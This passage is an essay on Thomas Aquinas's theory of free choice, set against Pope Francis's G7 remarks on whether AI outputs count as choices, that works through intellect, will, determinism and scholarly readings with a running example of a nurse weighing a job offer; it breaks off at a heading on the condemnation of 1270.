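# Free choice in Thomas Aquinas, and whether deterministic or sampled AI outputs can be choices

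## What is free choice, and why ask about it for AI outputs?

Free choice, in Latin *liberum arbitrium*, is the power to choose between alternatives by one's own rational judgment. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar and theologian, held that human beings have this power because they can reason about what to do, and that stones and sheep lack it. Computer programs now pick among options that people used to weigh for themselves, which raises the question of whether that picking counts as choice.

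Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding when he addressed the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024. The Vatican published the full text as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, based on "well-defined criteria" or "statistical inferences". Human beings choose too, but they are also "capable of deciding". He described a decision as a more strategic element of a choice that calls for practical evaluation. He connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, and concluded that decisions must always stay with people.

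Francis's wording covers two sorts of output. Tax software follows set criteria, so the same figures always yield the same bill. A statistical program works from patterns in data, and chance may affect its output. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can always take the continuation it scores highest, or it can draw one at random according to its probabilities. Francis's two sorts don't match fixed and random outputs exactly, since a program can use statistics to compute a score and still return the same score every time. The difference that matters for the question of choice is whether the input fixes the output or chance plays a part.

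Francis's example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts how likely the prisoner is to offend again from the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it may also have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin or credit rating. Francis feared that such a tool would in practice decide a person's future, although people keep developing and can surprise us. Two Vatican departments have since issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on artificial intelligence, which Francis's successor released in May 2026.

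Francis and Aquinas use the word "choice" differently, which can mislead readers. Francis uses it broadly enough to cover what machines do, and uses "decision" for a fuller act. Aquinas uses "choice" (*electio*) for a fuller act that includes weighing the options. Asking whether an AI output is a choice in Aquinas's sense is therefore close to asking whether it is a decision in Francis's.

### The powers behind a choice

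Aquinas explains a choice by the powers that produce it. One of these powers is the intellect, which we use to understand and to reason. For Aquinas, understanding is simply grasping a thing, and reasoning is moving from one known thing to another. A woman does both when she knows what health is and works out from her symptoms that she needs medicine. Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologica* (Benziger edition, 1947) that understanding and reasoning belong to a single power.

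An appetite is an inclination towards something that a being takes to be good. Some appetites follow the senses and others follow the intellect, and the two can conflict. In *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, Tobias Hoffmann and Cyrille Michon (2017) give the example of a person with gluten intolerance who craves a beer but also wants to avoid it. The craving is sensory, while the wish to avoid the beer comes from understanding what it will do. Aquinas calls the appetite that follows understanding the will, which Hoffmann and Michon call "rational appetite". In a St. Thomas Day lecture, Stephen Brock (2023) describes the will as our capacity to want what we think good and to shun what we think bad.

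Aquinas concludes in the *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, that because appetite follows knowledge, the whole character of freedom depends on the manner of knowing. On this view, whether a program can choose depends partly on whether, and how, it knows anything.

An end is what someone wants for its own sake, and a means is what she wants for the sake of an end. The woman wants the medicine because she wants to be well. Aquinas says that the will, strictly speaking, concerns the end and that choice concerns the means. He compares this to reasoning, where we assent to a conclusion because of a principle, just as we want the means because of the end. Hoffmann and Michon give the example of someone who wants to cross the sea. He must take a ship to do so, but he can still give up the crossing. Aquinas thinks that happiness is the exception, because nobody can give up wanting it,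 while no limited good compels the will in that way.

Deliberation, which Aquinas calls counsel (*consilium*), comes between wanting an end and choosing a means. Brock describes a man who needs a car. One is fast and sleek but expensive, while the other is cheap to run but clunky enough that his friends will laugh at him. He weighs the points for and against each, and may look at other cars as well. Choice ends the deliberation. For Aquinas, to choose is to "take one thing while refusing another". Brock adds that the word "decision" likewise comes from a word for cutting off.

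Two powers contribute to choice. Reason judges that one thing is preferable to another, and appetite accepts the judgment. Aristotle, whom Aquinas follows on much of this, left it in doubt which contribution counts for more. Aquinas sides with appetite. He reasons that what we choose is a means, that a means is good in the sense of being useful, and that the object of appetite is the good, so choice is principally an act of the will. To claim that a program chooses, in Aquinas's sense, is therefore to claim both that something in it compares the options and that something in it wants an end and accepts the result of the comparison for the sake of that end.

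Choosing is also distinct from carrying out the choice. A traveller can choose the morning train and then find the line closed. In *Question Twenty-Four* of the disputed questions on truth, Aquinas says that people always have the power to choose but not always the power to carry out their choice, so strictly they are free in choosing rather than in acting.

### Free will, free choice or free judgment

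The 1947 edition translates *liberum arbitrium* as "free-will", which sometimes reads oddly. One article asks whether free-will is a power distinct from the will, and the English wording makes it seem obvious that it is not. The question is a real one in Latin, because *liberum arbitrium* does not contain *voluntas*, the word for will. Aquinas first gives reasons for thinking that free choice and the will are two powers, then argues that they are one.

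Stephen Wang objects to "free will", the usual translation of *liberum arbitrium*, because it assumes that freedom belongs to the will. Medieval writers disagreed about whether it belonged to the will, reason, some other faculty, or none at all. Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, lists "free choice", "free judgment" and "free decision" as alternatives and then settles on plain "freedom". Hoffmann and Michon leave the phrase in Latin because, they argue, each medieval author defined it differently and would need a separate translation. Brock generally prefers "free choice" or "free decision". He says the will is not free about everything, and people who hear "free will" tend to look for freedom where nobody is choosing anything.

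"Free judgment" is the most literal of these, and Aquinas explains free choice as a free judgment about acting or not acting. But the phrase emphasizes the intellect and can be misunderstood. A person who follows a valid proof cannot help agreeing with its conclusion, so her judgment does not look free. Aquinas replies that he means the judgment involved in choosing, not judgments about conclusions in the sciences. "Free choice" names the whole power by its proper act, which leaves "free judgment" for the judgment within that act. The agent reaches that judgment by comparing options and can examine and revise it.

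Aquinas uses the expression "free will" (*libera voluntas*) even for cases in which there is no choice. He holds that people want happiness necessarily, but he calls the will free in wanting it because nobody forces the wish on them. Free will in this broad sense requires that the act come from the agent's own will, as Hoffmann and Michon explain, whereas free choice also requires alternatives.

The word "will" causes further problems with AI. Discussions of whether a program has free will tend to stop at whether it has a will, and both sides usually think they know the answer. The question of free choice starts from an act that one can look for, which is taking one option and refusing another because of a judgment. The will is still one part of the analysis, since on Aquinas's account a choice needs an appetite.

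### Determinism, compatibilism and libertarianism

Determinism is the thesis that the past state of the world, together with the laws of nature, makes every event necessary, including human choices. If someone could wind the world back to yesterday morning and let it run again, everything would happen exactly as before. Indeterminism is the thesis that at least some events could go differently with the same past and the same laws. Neither thesis is about freedom, and two further positions concern whether free choice is compatible with determinism.

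Wang mentions a woman who needs a salary and can become either a teacher or a car mechanic. Suppose she becomes a teacher. Compatibilism is the view that she may have chosen freely even if determinism is true. On the usual version, her choice was free if it came, in the right way, from her own wishes and beliefs, whatever caused them. "She could have chosen otherwise" then means that she would have chosen otherwise if she had wanted or believed something else.

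Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political movement of that name, is the view that people choose freely and that this requires determinism to be false. A libertarian says that she could have become a mechanic even with the same past, wishes and beliefs. Someone who thinks that determinism is true and rules out free choice is neither a libertarian nor a compatibilist.

Libertarians need more than indeterminism, since an event that merely happens by chance is not yet anyone's choice. Brock insists that free choice, as Aquinas understands it, is not a power to act at random, and that choices have both reasons and causes. For example, a student might stop work to get a pizza because she is hungry. Her hunger is a cause of the choice, but she could still skip the meal as a penance or to prove that she can. On this view, a cause threatens freedom only when it makes every other outcome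 impossible.

Modern terms such as "determinism" and "compatibilism" fit Aquinas imperfectly. Hoffmann and Michon note that he never discusses determinism by laws of nature. For him, causes are things with powers, and some causes act without making their effects necessary. He asks instead whether a thing is "determined to one", meaning that its nature gives it a single response in given circumstances. Hoffmann and Michon therefore use "compatibilism" broadly, for the view that free choice can exist alongside necessity, whatever its source. In those terms they read Aquinas as a libertarian, disagreeing with scholars who read him as a compatibilist.

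In computing, "deterministic" has a narrower meaning. It describes a program that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input under the same settings. A pocket calculator is deterministic in this sense whether or not the universe is. Showing that a program is deterministic therefore leaves open whether human choices have the kind of openness that libertarians think free choice requires.

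### Three questions about an output

Suppose that the program in Francis's example advises a judge to keep a man in prison. We can ask whether it could have advised anything else, whether it judged the man's case at all, and who is responsible for the advice if it turns out to be wrong. Arguments about AI and choice often treat a "no" to one of these questions as settling the others. The following sections take the questions in order.

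Whether the program could have given different advice depends on what "could" means. It might well have done so if it had been given a different file, and many compatibilists count this as being able to do otherwise. Given the same file, it could have done so only if chance plays some part in how it works.

The question of judgment concerns how the output came about. Aquinas says a falling stone moves without judgment, while a sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it must flee. A human being judges by comparison, and can also judge her own judgment, because she understands what an end is, what a means is, and how the means relates to the end. A process can have more than one possible outcome without involving judgment, as a coin toss does.

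The question of who answers for the advice is about imputation, which means attributing an act to someone as their own, so that praise, blame or a duty to answer for it can follow. Aquinas ties imputation closely to free choice. Without free choice, he says, commands, prohibitions, rewards and punishments would be pointless. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* reserves the standing of a true "moral agent" for human beings, who exercise freedom in their decisions and accept the consequences.

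Yet people sometimes answer for what they could not help at the time. Aristotle held a drunken man responsible for what he did after losing control of himself, because getting drunk had been up to him, and Aquinas agreed. The philosopher Eleonore Stump reads Aquinas as holding that a person can be morally responsible without any ability to do otherwise. Hoffmann and Michon disagree, and read him as holding that an unavoidable act is blameworthy only when it results from an earlier act that the person could have avoided.

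## Why does Aquinas think no particular good compels the will?

Hoffmann and Michon disagree with Stump about responsibility, but both sides hold that Aquinas thinks free choice requires alternatives. Aquinas traces those alternatives to the way people want things and think about them. A person wants things because they seem good to her. None of her options seems good in every respect, so none compels her.

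He made this argument several times, in the *Summa*, in the disputed questions on truth and in the disputed questions on evil. The versions differ in emphasis. Taken together they give an argument in seven steps:

1. The will is the appetite that follows understanding, so a person can will a thing only if she understands it as good in some way.
2. By its nature the will tends to the good as such, and so to the universal good, meaning what is good in every respect.
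3. An object moves the will necessarily only if it is good from every point of view, or if the person sees that she cannot be happy without it.
4. Every particular good is good in some respects and lacking in others, and reason can consider it from either side.
5. So no particular good moves the will necessarily, unless the person sees it as indispensable to happiness.
6. Choice concerns means, and the means people choose between are particular goods of this dispensable kind.
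7. So people choose freely and not by necessity.

We can test each step with an example. Marta is a nurse in Leeds, and a hospital in Bristol has offered her a job. The pay is better and the work more interesting, but she would have to move away from her friends and her father, whom she visits every Sunday. The hospital wants an answer by Friday.

### What the will wants by nature

Aquinas's argument for freedom starts from necessity. In *The Will*, question 82 of the *Summa*'s first part, he defines the necessary as what cannot not be, and he distinguishes several kinds. Natural necessity comes from what a thing is, which is why the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Something can also be necessary for an end, as food is for life and a horse is for a journey, because without it people fail to reach the end or reach it badly. The necessity of coercion arises when someone forces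 a man to act so that he cannot do the opposite.

Coercion is the one kind of necessity that contradicts willing. To will something is to be inclined towards it, so nobody can be forced to will, just as a stone's fall can't be both natural to the stone and imposed on it. Natural necessity doesn't conflict with willing, and Aquinas thinks the will is subject to it. The will necessarily holds to happiness as the intellect holds to its first principles, such as the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. People rely on that principle to prove other things, but they don't prove it. Similarly, Marta doesn't deliberate about whether to be happy. She deliberates about Bristol because she wants to be happy, and if she wanted nothing for its own sake, she would have no basis for deliberating.

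Aquinas does not think Marta is free merely because nobody forces her. In the sixth of his disputed questions on evil, *Quaestiones disputatae De malo*, he reports the opinion that the will chooses by necessity but without coercion. He rejects it as heretical because it would take away merit and demerit from human acts. He accepts that we want happiness by necessity, without being forced, but denies that we choose by necessity. He explains this difference by what the will is for.

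Aquinas argues in New Advent's *Question 10. The manner in which the will is moved* that every nature has one corresponding thing, which is as general as the nature itself. The intellect is a general power whose object is the true, and the will is an equally general power whose object is the good. Many particular goods come under the good in general, and nature does not determine the will to any of them.

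The argument uses two different ideas, "good in general" and "good in every respect." Good in general is what Marta finds in anything she wants, whether the Bristol salary or an evening at home. Something good in every respect would be a single object that lacked nothing. Aquinas connects the two ideas by supposing that an object attracts the will only to the extent that it is good. An object that has some goods but lacks others leaves the person something else to want, and only an object that lacked no good would leave nothing else to want.

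*The Will* makes the same point in terms of movers and things moved. A mover moves a thing necessarily when its power covers everything the thing is capable of. A hard enough push moves a cart because nothing in the cart can counteract it. The will is capable of a universal and perfect good, so no particular good covers everything it could want. The Bristol salary satisfies Marta's wish for security but not her wish to see her father on Sundays.

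### What reason can see in a job offer

In his question *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, Aquinas says that the will can tend to whatever reason can grasp as good. In every particular good, reason can consider either some good it has or some good it lacks, and the lack looks bad. Marta can therefore see the post in Bristol as one to take or as one to avoid. She can also see some good in not acting, so leaving the matter alone may appeal to her.

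For Aquinas, the absence of even one good counts as a "non-good", so Marta can find something missing in the job even if the job itself has no fault. By taking it, she gives up whatever else she might have done with those years. Wang rightly calls this "a huge claim", because it means that people have alternatives all the time, not only in the rare moments when two options balance.

Aquinas compares the will with sight. Open eyes must see an object in front of them that is coloured in every respect, unless they turn away. But if the object is coloured in only some respects, a person can look at the part without colour and so need not see it. Particular goods are like this second object, because the will can approve them or set them aside, depending on the point of view.

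Aquinas says reason can take more than one point of view on an action because actions are contingent, meaning that they can happen or not happen, and about contingent things reason "may follow opposite courses". His evidence is rhetoric and dialectic, which argues from plausible premises instead of certain ones. A good speaker can make a case for either side of a dispute, but nobody can make an equally good case for and against a theorem. One of Marta's friends could argue for Bristol and another for Leeds without either saying anything false.

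The intellect has to accept a conclusion once it sees that denying it would mean denying the first principles. It doesn't have to accept the conclusion before it sees that connection, and a contingent statement has no such connection. Aquinas says the will behaves in much the same way. Some goods have no necessary connection with happiness, since a person can be happy without them, and she doesn't have to will those. Marta can be happy without the Bristol post, so wanting to be happy doesn't commit her to taking it.

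Aquinas considers the objection that wanting an end should make people choose the means, because the end is to the means as a principle is to its conclusion, and conclusions follow necessarily from principles. He replies in *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will* that a conclusion follows necessarily only when the principles could not be true without it. Similarly, an end can usually be reached by more than one means, and even when there is only one, people don't always think of it as the only one.

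Aquinas adds that practical conclusions follow from principles that are necessary only on a condition, as in "If he runs, he is in motion". Wang takes this brief remark much further, arguing that a person facing two workable options can reach a single answer only by adding a condition to the end she started with. Marta wants a satisfying working life, and that doesn't determine which city she should choose. If she wants the best-paid working life open to her, she should choose Bristol. But nothing in her original wish required this change, and she could instead have wanted a satisfying working life near her family. In choosing a job, she also partly decides what she wants from one.

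Wang's reading goes beyond what Aquinas wrote in that reply, which is only a sentence or two long. But it fits the rest of the argument, because it explains how someone can reason well and still have something left to choose.

### The stone, the sheep and the human being

This does not yet explain why other things in nature lack alternatives, when a stone could roll left or right and a sheep could run or stay. Aquinas answers by ranking things according to how they come to move.

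At the bottom are things moved by force, which *Question Twenty-Four* describes as having their source of movement outside them and contributing nothing to it, like a stone thrown upwards. A falling stone falls because of its own heaviness, but it doesn't move itself, since it has no part that moves another part and it received its heaviness from whatever produced it. It also knows nothing, so it moves without judgment.

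A sheep that flees a wolf moves itself and judges, but it doesn't compare. Aquinas explains in *The Will* that the senses take in one thing, which determines what the animal's appetite will do. Reason compares several things, so any of them can move a human being, but none has to. Marta, for example, can compare Bristol, Leeds and the option of asking for another week.

Aquinas considers the objection that a sheep seems to prefer some things to others, since it eats one kind of grass and leaves another. He replies that the sheep's appetite is naturally fixed on the grass it eats, and that it goes for that grass without choosing, as fire goes up instead of down. He explains the more impressive feats of animals by comparing them with clocks, whose orderly movement comes from the clockmaker's reason.

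His evidence is that animals of one species behave alike. All swallows build their nests in the same way, and bees are skilled only at making honeycombs. This is fairly weak support, because human beings agree about many things without losing the power to choose, and a species can share a general way of building while individuals adjust to the site. In this account, the sheep and Marta differ in how they judge, and uniform behaviour is at most a sign of that difference. If some animals could compare options, Aquinas would have put them on the wrong step, but the steps would still be distinct.

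Aquinas allows animals something that resembles free choice, which he calls "a sort of conditional freedom". A sheep can run if it judges that it should, and can stay if it doesn't. But it can reach only one judgment about the wolf, so its action is restricted too.

This passage deserves more attention in discussions of whether Aquinas was a compatibilist. The sheep would act differently if it judged differently, which is all that many compatibilists mean by being able to do otherwise. Aquinas still denies that the sheep has free choice, so for him free choice also requires that something about the judgment itself be open. A compatibilist can still reply that the sheep lacks the right kind of judgment, one that responds to comparison, and that such a judgment could be free even if it had only one possible result in a given case.

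### Judging one's own judgment

In *Question Twenty-Four* Aquinas explains what makes a judgment open in the required way. Unless something interferes, action follows appetite, and appetite follows knowledge. So if a person's judgment is not in her power, neither are her wants or actions. Aquinas says her judgment is in her power to the extent that she can judge that judgment itself.

For example, Marta concludes on Monday that she ought to go to Bristol. On Tuesday she asks herself why, and realizes she had been comparing her salary with her brother's. She then asks whether earning as much as he does has anything to do with what she wants from her work, and sees that it doesn't. So she drops the conclusion and starts again.

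Marta can do this only because she understands ends and means, and so can ask whether a particular means serves her end. Aquinas says that animals are ignorant of the basis of their judgments, so they cannot review those judgments. He therefore places the "whole root of freedom" in reason, even though he classes choice as an act of the will.

Monday's conclusion is in Marta's power because she can judge it on Tuesday. She doesn't also have to review Tuesday's verdict on Wednesday, and so on without end, because the condition requires only that she can examine a judgment. Aquinas also limits what there is to examine. He says that we accept first principles naturally, without testing them, and test everything else in their light, and that we approve of our last end in the same natural way. Marta can ask whether more money would make her happy, but she doesn't need to ask whether to be happy.

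Those answers stop the review from going on forever, but they don't show that any particular review could have turned out differently. The condition doesn't specify whether Marta had the power to notice the comparison with her brother or whether it just occurred to her.

People also judge under the influence of things they didn't choose. Aquinas considers the objection that a person's character determines what seems good to her and that nobody chooses how she is born. He accepts much of it. Bodily temperament, habits and passions all incline people to choose some things and reject others. Marta may be timid, so that staying put always looks attractive. But he thinks that reason can still judge these inclinations, and that people have some power to acquire habits or get rid of them. If Marta knows she is timid, she can allow for it when she judges.

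Strong passion is a harder case, and in the New Advent text of Question 10 Aquinas distinguishes two forms of it. Anger or desire can become so violent that a person loses the use of reason and follows the impulse as an animal does, by necessity and without any act of will. More often, passion clouds reason without removing it entirely, and the will remains free to the extent that reason remains. So free choice can be absent for a time in a being that normally has it.

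### Specification and exercise

Marta's choice can be open in two ways. One concerns what she wills, such as accepting or refusing the post, and Aquinas calls this the specification of the act. The other concerns whether she wills anything about it at all, and he calls this the exercise of the act. In Hoffmann and Michon's example, starting to deliberate about how to get well is a matter of exercise, while wanting to take this medicine now is a matter of specification.

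The argument about good and lack concerns specification. Question 10 also has a much shorter argument about exercise. Whatever the object is, a person has the power not to think of it, and if she isn't thinking of it, she isn't actually willing it. In the comparison with sight, this corresponds to turning one's eyes away. Marta can leave the letter in a drawer on Tuesday evening and watch a film, even if the hospital doubles the salary. The same is true of happiness, since nobody has to be thinking about it at any given moment. In *Disputed Question About Evil*, Aquinas also concludes that necessity never governs the exercise of choice.

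The two go together in an ordinary decision. In *Of That Which Moves The Will*, Aquinas says that the will moves the intellect to exercise its power, because knowing the truth is one of the goods a person can want. The intellect moves the will as to what it wills, by presenting the object. Marta thinks about the offer because she wants to, and what she then wants depends on what she thinks. Aquinas says this is not a circle, because each power moves the other in a different respect.

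Marta can't want to think about the offer unless she already has it in mind, which raises the question of how the process starts. Aquinas agrees that an act of understanding comes before every act of will, but he denies that an act of will comes before every act of understanding, so the series starts in the intellect. He says in *The Will* that God, an intellect higher than ours, is the source of our deliberating. He also holds that God moves each thing in a way that suits its nature, and so moves the will without determining it to one thing by necessity.

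Readers who don't accept the theology need another account of what starts a train of thought. The arrival of a letter would be enough. Marta then doesn't control how the thought begins, only whether she goes on with it or drops it. The freedom of exercise still seems worth having on these terms. But if she keeps dropping the thought until Saturday, she will lose the post without ever having judged against it.

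### The good that nobody can refuse

Aquinas's argument allows an exception for an object that is good from every point of view. A person who thought about such an object would have to will it, because she could find nothing in it to turn away from. Happiness, understood as the perfect good that lacks nothing, is such an object, so nobody can will to be unhappy. A man who gives up pleasure or wealth does so because he thinks that he will be better off in some way, or that it is a better way to live.

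This leaves open what happiness consists in. Aquinas thinks it consists in union with God, but many people don't want God at all. In *The Will* he answers this objection by returning to the comparison with proof. A student who hasn't yet followed the proof doesn't have to accept the theorem, even though it follows from the principles. In the same way, Aquinas argues, happiness is found only in God, but people in this life don't see the connection with certainty, so they don't will God by necessity. Those who see God's essence, as Christians believe the blessed in heaven do, will God as necessarily as everyone else wills to be happy.

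A good is irresistible, then, only if it is perfect, or necessary for having what is perfect, and the person sees clearly that it is. Even a perfect good doesn't compel someone who sees it only dimly. Marta might be convinced that Bristol is her only chance of happiness. If she saw this with the certainty of a proof, Aquinas would have to say that she could not turn Bristol down. But she can't see it, because it isn't true and because she can always imagine being happy somewhere else.

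Aquinas also lists being and living among the things that people will by necessity, because nobody can reach the last end without them. The abstract of *Disputed Question About Evil* likewise excludes being, living and understanding from the goods among which the will can choose. Yet people do give up their lives, some for others and some in despair. Aquinas's best answer is his remark that people don't always consider an indispensable means as indispensable. A soldier who covers a grenade with his body isn't thinking of staying alive as the condition of every other good. He may also believe that death doesn't end his chance of happiness. If that answer is right, life moves the will necessarily only when people consider it indispensable, and they can consider it in other ways.

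People cannot refuse happiness, but they can still choose among different means to it, because there are different ways of being happy. According to Hoffmann and Michon, this holds even for the blessed. They suggest that angels, for example, may be able to choose which other angels to talk to and what to talk about.

### Can Marta turn the offer down tonight?

It is Thursday night, and Marta, who has been thinking about the better pay, is about to accept the Bristol post. For Aquinas, the post doesn't compel her because reason can find a lack in it. This may mean that she could turn it down if she looked at it in a different way, or that she can turn it down tonight, looking at it as she now does. If Aquinas wants to say that she has alternatives at the moment of choosing, he needs more than the first, weaker claim.

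The comparison with sight supports only the weaker claim. Anyone who looks at the uncoloured part of a thing fails to see the coloured thing, so it doesn't force itself on his sight. But something must still turn his gaze to one part or the other, and that might be the man himself or a noise. So even if the object doesn't determine where he looks, something else might.

Aquinas makes the gap harder to ignore in *Question Twenty-Four*, where he says that a person's general judgment can conflict with what she wants, but her judgment about this particular act here and now never can. His example is a man who knows that fornication is wrong but judges that this act, now, is good for him. If that is right, then once Marta judges that accepting is the thing for her to do tonight, she doesn't also want to refuse. Her power to refuse therefore depends on her power to see the offer differently.

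Wang quotes David Gallagher, another interpreter of Aquinas, who sees the same problem. Gallagher argues that if a person has no control over how goods appear to her, she cannot act otherwise and isn't responsible for what she does. He answers that how things appear depends largely on the person, and that her contribution is always voluntary to some degree. Aquinas's account can support this answer. Marta can stop dwelling on the salary, which is the freedom of exercise, or she can ask whether her judgment was a good one. But to turn her attention elsewhere, she must see some good in doing so, and we can ask whether she controlled how that good appeared to her.

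A better reply is that Marta compares. The sheep has one thing before it, so it could act differently only if something else came along, whereas Marta considers the pay and her father together. Her description of the job already includes what the job lacks, so she doesn't have to swap it for another. This fits well with Wang's reading, on which deliberation leaves her with several reasonable conclusions at the same time. If she has both the pay and her father in view, and each gives her a reason to act, then she can refuse the job tonight, and not only under some other description.

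This reply still doesn't fully support I-II's claim that we can find a lack in "any" particular good. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a woman who sees a child drowning and immediately jumps into the water. Hoffmann and Michon discuss the case because Wolf thinks the woman deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise. Rescuing the child is a particular good, and it lacks something, since it will ruin the woman's clothes. She might even notice this, but it is hard to believe that noticing it gives her the ability to walk on. Aquinas could answer that she is able to walk on but never would, since having a power doesn't make it at all likely that one will use it. Perhaps so, but then the ability comes from something other than the lack in the rescue, which is far too small to give anyone a reason to walk on.

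Interpreters draw different conclusions from this. Andrews, in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*, reads the disputed questions on evil as compatibilist and traces the alternatives partly to the indeterminacy of the intellect. Hoffmann and Michon also start from the intellect but reach a libertarian reading. They stress that practical reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a person can always revise her conclusion by changing or adding a premise. Marta can add on Thursday night that her father is getting old. This supports the libertarian reading only if she can add it with everything else as it is, and not merely if the thought happens to occur to her.

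So the lack in every particular good shows only that the goodness of the Bristol post does not by itself make Marta accept it. To conclude that she can refuse it on Thursday night, Aquinas has to add that she has power over her own attention and judgment. He does claim this when he discusses exercise and judging one's judgment, but he doesn't derive it from the limits of the goods she is comparing. And if reason's last judgment fixes the choice, Marta has to use that power before she reaches that judgment.

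## Does reason's final judgment fix the choice?

Marta stops deliberating and concludes that, all things considered, she should take a job in Bristol. If she must now accept, her freedom depends on whether the conclusion was up to her, and it may have come from her upbringing, her temperament or a remark someone made at work. If she can still refuse, she would seem to do so for no reason. Hoffmann and Michon pose the problem of intellectual determinism as a dilemma of this kind, in which free choice looks threatened either way.

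Intellectual determinism is the view that reason's final practical judgment fixes the choice and that the agent doesn't control that judgment. Judgments made earlier in deliberation are provisional. Marta may judge that the job has many advantages but is a long way from her father, and she can drop that judgment. She may also judge in conscience that she ought to stay near him, go on deliberating, and end by judging that tonight the money counts for more. So acting against conscience doesn't by itself show that people can choose against their final judgment.

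Interpreters of Aquinas mostly agree that a person chooses only what she judges good in some way. They disagree about the converse, namely whether she must choose what she finally judges she should do. If she must, Hoffmann and Michon think one can argue as follows:

1. If Marta finally judges that she should accept, she will accept, and she can't break this connection.
2. By the time she chooses, she has already made the judgment, and nobody can undo the past.
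3. So she can't avoid accepting.

The inference relies on the principle that if A is necessary, and B necessarily follows from A, then B is necessary too. Aquinas does not dispute this principle even when he answers arguments that depend on it, which suggests that he accepts it.

The argument proves little by itself, though. A man who has jumped off a diving board can't avoid getting wet, but he may have jumped freely. Likewise, Marta may be bound by her judgment now and still have made it freely. The determinist also has to claim that she didn't control the judgment while making it, and most of the dispute over Aquinas is about that claim.

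### How intellect and will move each other

Aquinas's answer has to come from his account of how the intellect and the will move each other. In that account, the will sets the intellect to work, and the intellect presents the will with its object. Strictly, Marta does both, using two powers. Medieval writers say, as shorthand, that the intellect judges and the will chooses.

Kristinsson, in *The Rationalist of Aquino*, finds three arguments for the will's freedom in Aquinas and thinks each falls short. According to the first, Marta can always withhold her consent, even when reason presents Bristol as clearly the best option. That power lets her accept Bristol or do nothing, but not choose Leeds.

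The second argument is that she can stop thinking about Bristol before she reaches a conclusion. Kristinsson asks why she would stop. If she judges that it would be good to stop, then a judgment governs the stopping as well. If she stops without such a judgment, she hasn't performed an act of will, because Aquinas defines the will as an inclination that follows an understanding of the good. Either way, the same problem arises for her stopping.

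The third is the argument that every particular good lacks something, so reason could have presented Bristol as a thing to avoid. Kristinsson accepts this but points out that it shows only that things could have gone differently, not that Marta could have made them go differently.

The problem with the second argument may lead to a regress. To control her choice, Marta must control the judgment behind it. To control that judgment, she must direct her attention by an act of will, which needs a judgment of its own. In *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, Dewan raises this difficulty about David Gallagher's interpretation, in which the will must somehow determine which aspect of a thing the intellect considers.

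Aquinas avoids an infinite regress by letting the series begin with a thought that nobody willed. But Marta doesn't control that thought, which is just what a determinist would want. Andrews reports that Thomas Loughran reads Aquinas as a compatibilist partly for this reason. Loughran argues that if deliberation begins with apprehensions that the will doesn't command, nothing in the will is left open.

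Andrews replies that the first apprehension doesn't usually necessitate the will. He seems right. A series of steps can start outside a person's control and still include one that the previous step doesn't determine. Marta didn't choose to receive the letter, but it doesn't follow that the letter determined what she did next. In this reply, though, Andrews doesn't explain how she gets from several possible outcomes to one.

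Aquinas considers the objection that a hungry man at an equal distance from two equally appetizing portions of food can't move towards either. He answers that nothing prevents the man from noticing some respect in which one of them is better. Colleen McCluskey, another interpreter, takes this to mean that the man can compare size, taste, texture and so on until he finds a difference. But as Andrews points out, something must then decide which feature the man compares first. Andrews thinks that either the regress starts again or the will at some point just chooses.

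### Readings on which the judgment does fix the choice

Intellectualism, as Hoffmann and Michon define it, is the view that acts of the intellect fully account for every act of the will, and voluntarism is the view that they don't. This distinction is often confused with the one between compatibilism and incompatibilism, but neither view settles whether Aquinas was a compatibilist, and scholars have defended all four combinations.

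The simplest compatibilist reading is intellectualist. Henry of Ghent, a theologian who wrote shortly after Aquinas's death, criticized Aquinas for holding this view, and Jeffrey Hause has more recently presented it as at least a well-grounded interpretation. Hause argues mainly that people don't control what they understand or what convinces them. If the argument from salary strikes Marta as strong, she can't decide to find it weak. Aquinas does say that the will can turn the mind to another subject and can even make it accept a statement that isn't evident. But on this reading, these powers don't make Marta's choice independent of her judgments, because whenever she turns her mind elsewhere, an earlier judgment explains why.

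Several texts support Hause. Aquinas writes in the *Summa* that it is in the nature of the will's movement to follow the judgment of reason, and that we choose what we judge, after deliberating, that we should do. On the other side, Hoffmann and Michon quote the disputed questions on truth: "For the will does not follow reason of necessity." Only two questions later, Aquinas denies that a person's judgment about a particular act here and now can conflict with her desire.

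Aquinas probably didn't contradict himself in passages so close together. They agree if no judgment becomes final until the will adheres to it. Marta's thought that she should accept would then be one judgment among others until she settled on it. After that she couldn't be at odds with it, because settling on it was partly an act of will. This makes Hause's reading harder to defend, because the will would help produce the judgment that is supposed to govern it. It doesn't refute him, because he can still ask what moved her to settle.

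Robert Pasnau's compatibilism gives the will a larger role. On his reading, a person can reject a judgment that conflicts with her long-term goals and settled desires, so a single judgment of reason doesn't determine her choice. But those goals and desires are themselves subject to necessity, and they necessitate her choice. When Aquinas denies that we choose by necessity, Pasnau takes him to mean only that human beings don't always and unchangeably do the same thing. On this view, Marta could have refused in the sense that a woman with different priorities would have refused.

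Pasnau's reading explains how people differ from sheep, which can't check an impulse against a plan for their lives, without requiring a power to choose differently in exactly the same situation. Hoffmann and Michon object that Pasnau cites no text in which Aquinas says that these higher desires necessitate choice. They add that Aquinas's comparison of people with animals would have been the natural place to say so, but there he says that a human being, unlike a sheep, can accept or refuse what happens to her.

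Kristinsson also thinks that the will depends on reason, but he denies that this is a defect. Aquinas attributes free choice to the intellect and will working together, and a will that picked without considering the alternatives would merely grab at one of them. That seems a good answer to one half of the dilemma, the worry that a choice guided by reason can't be the will's own. But the cooperation of the two powers doesn't resolve the other half, the worry that Marta doesn't control the guidance.

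### The condemnation of 1270

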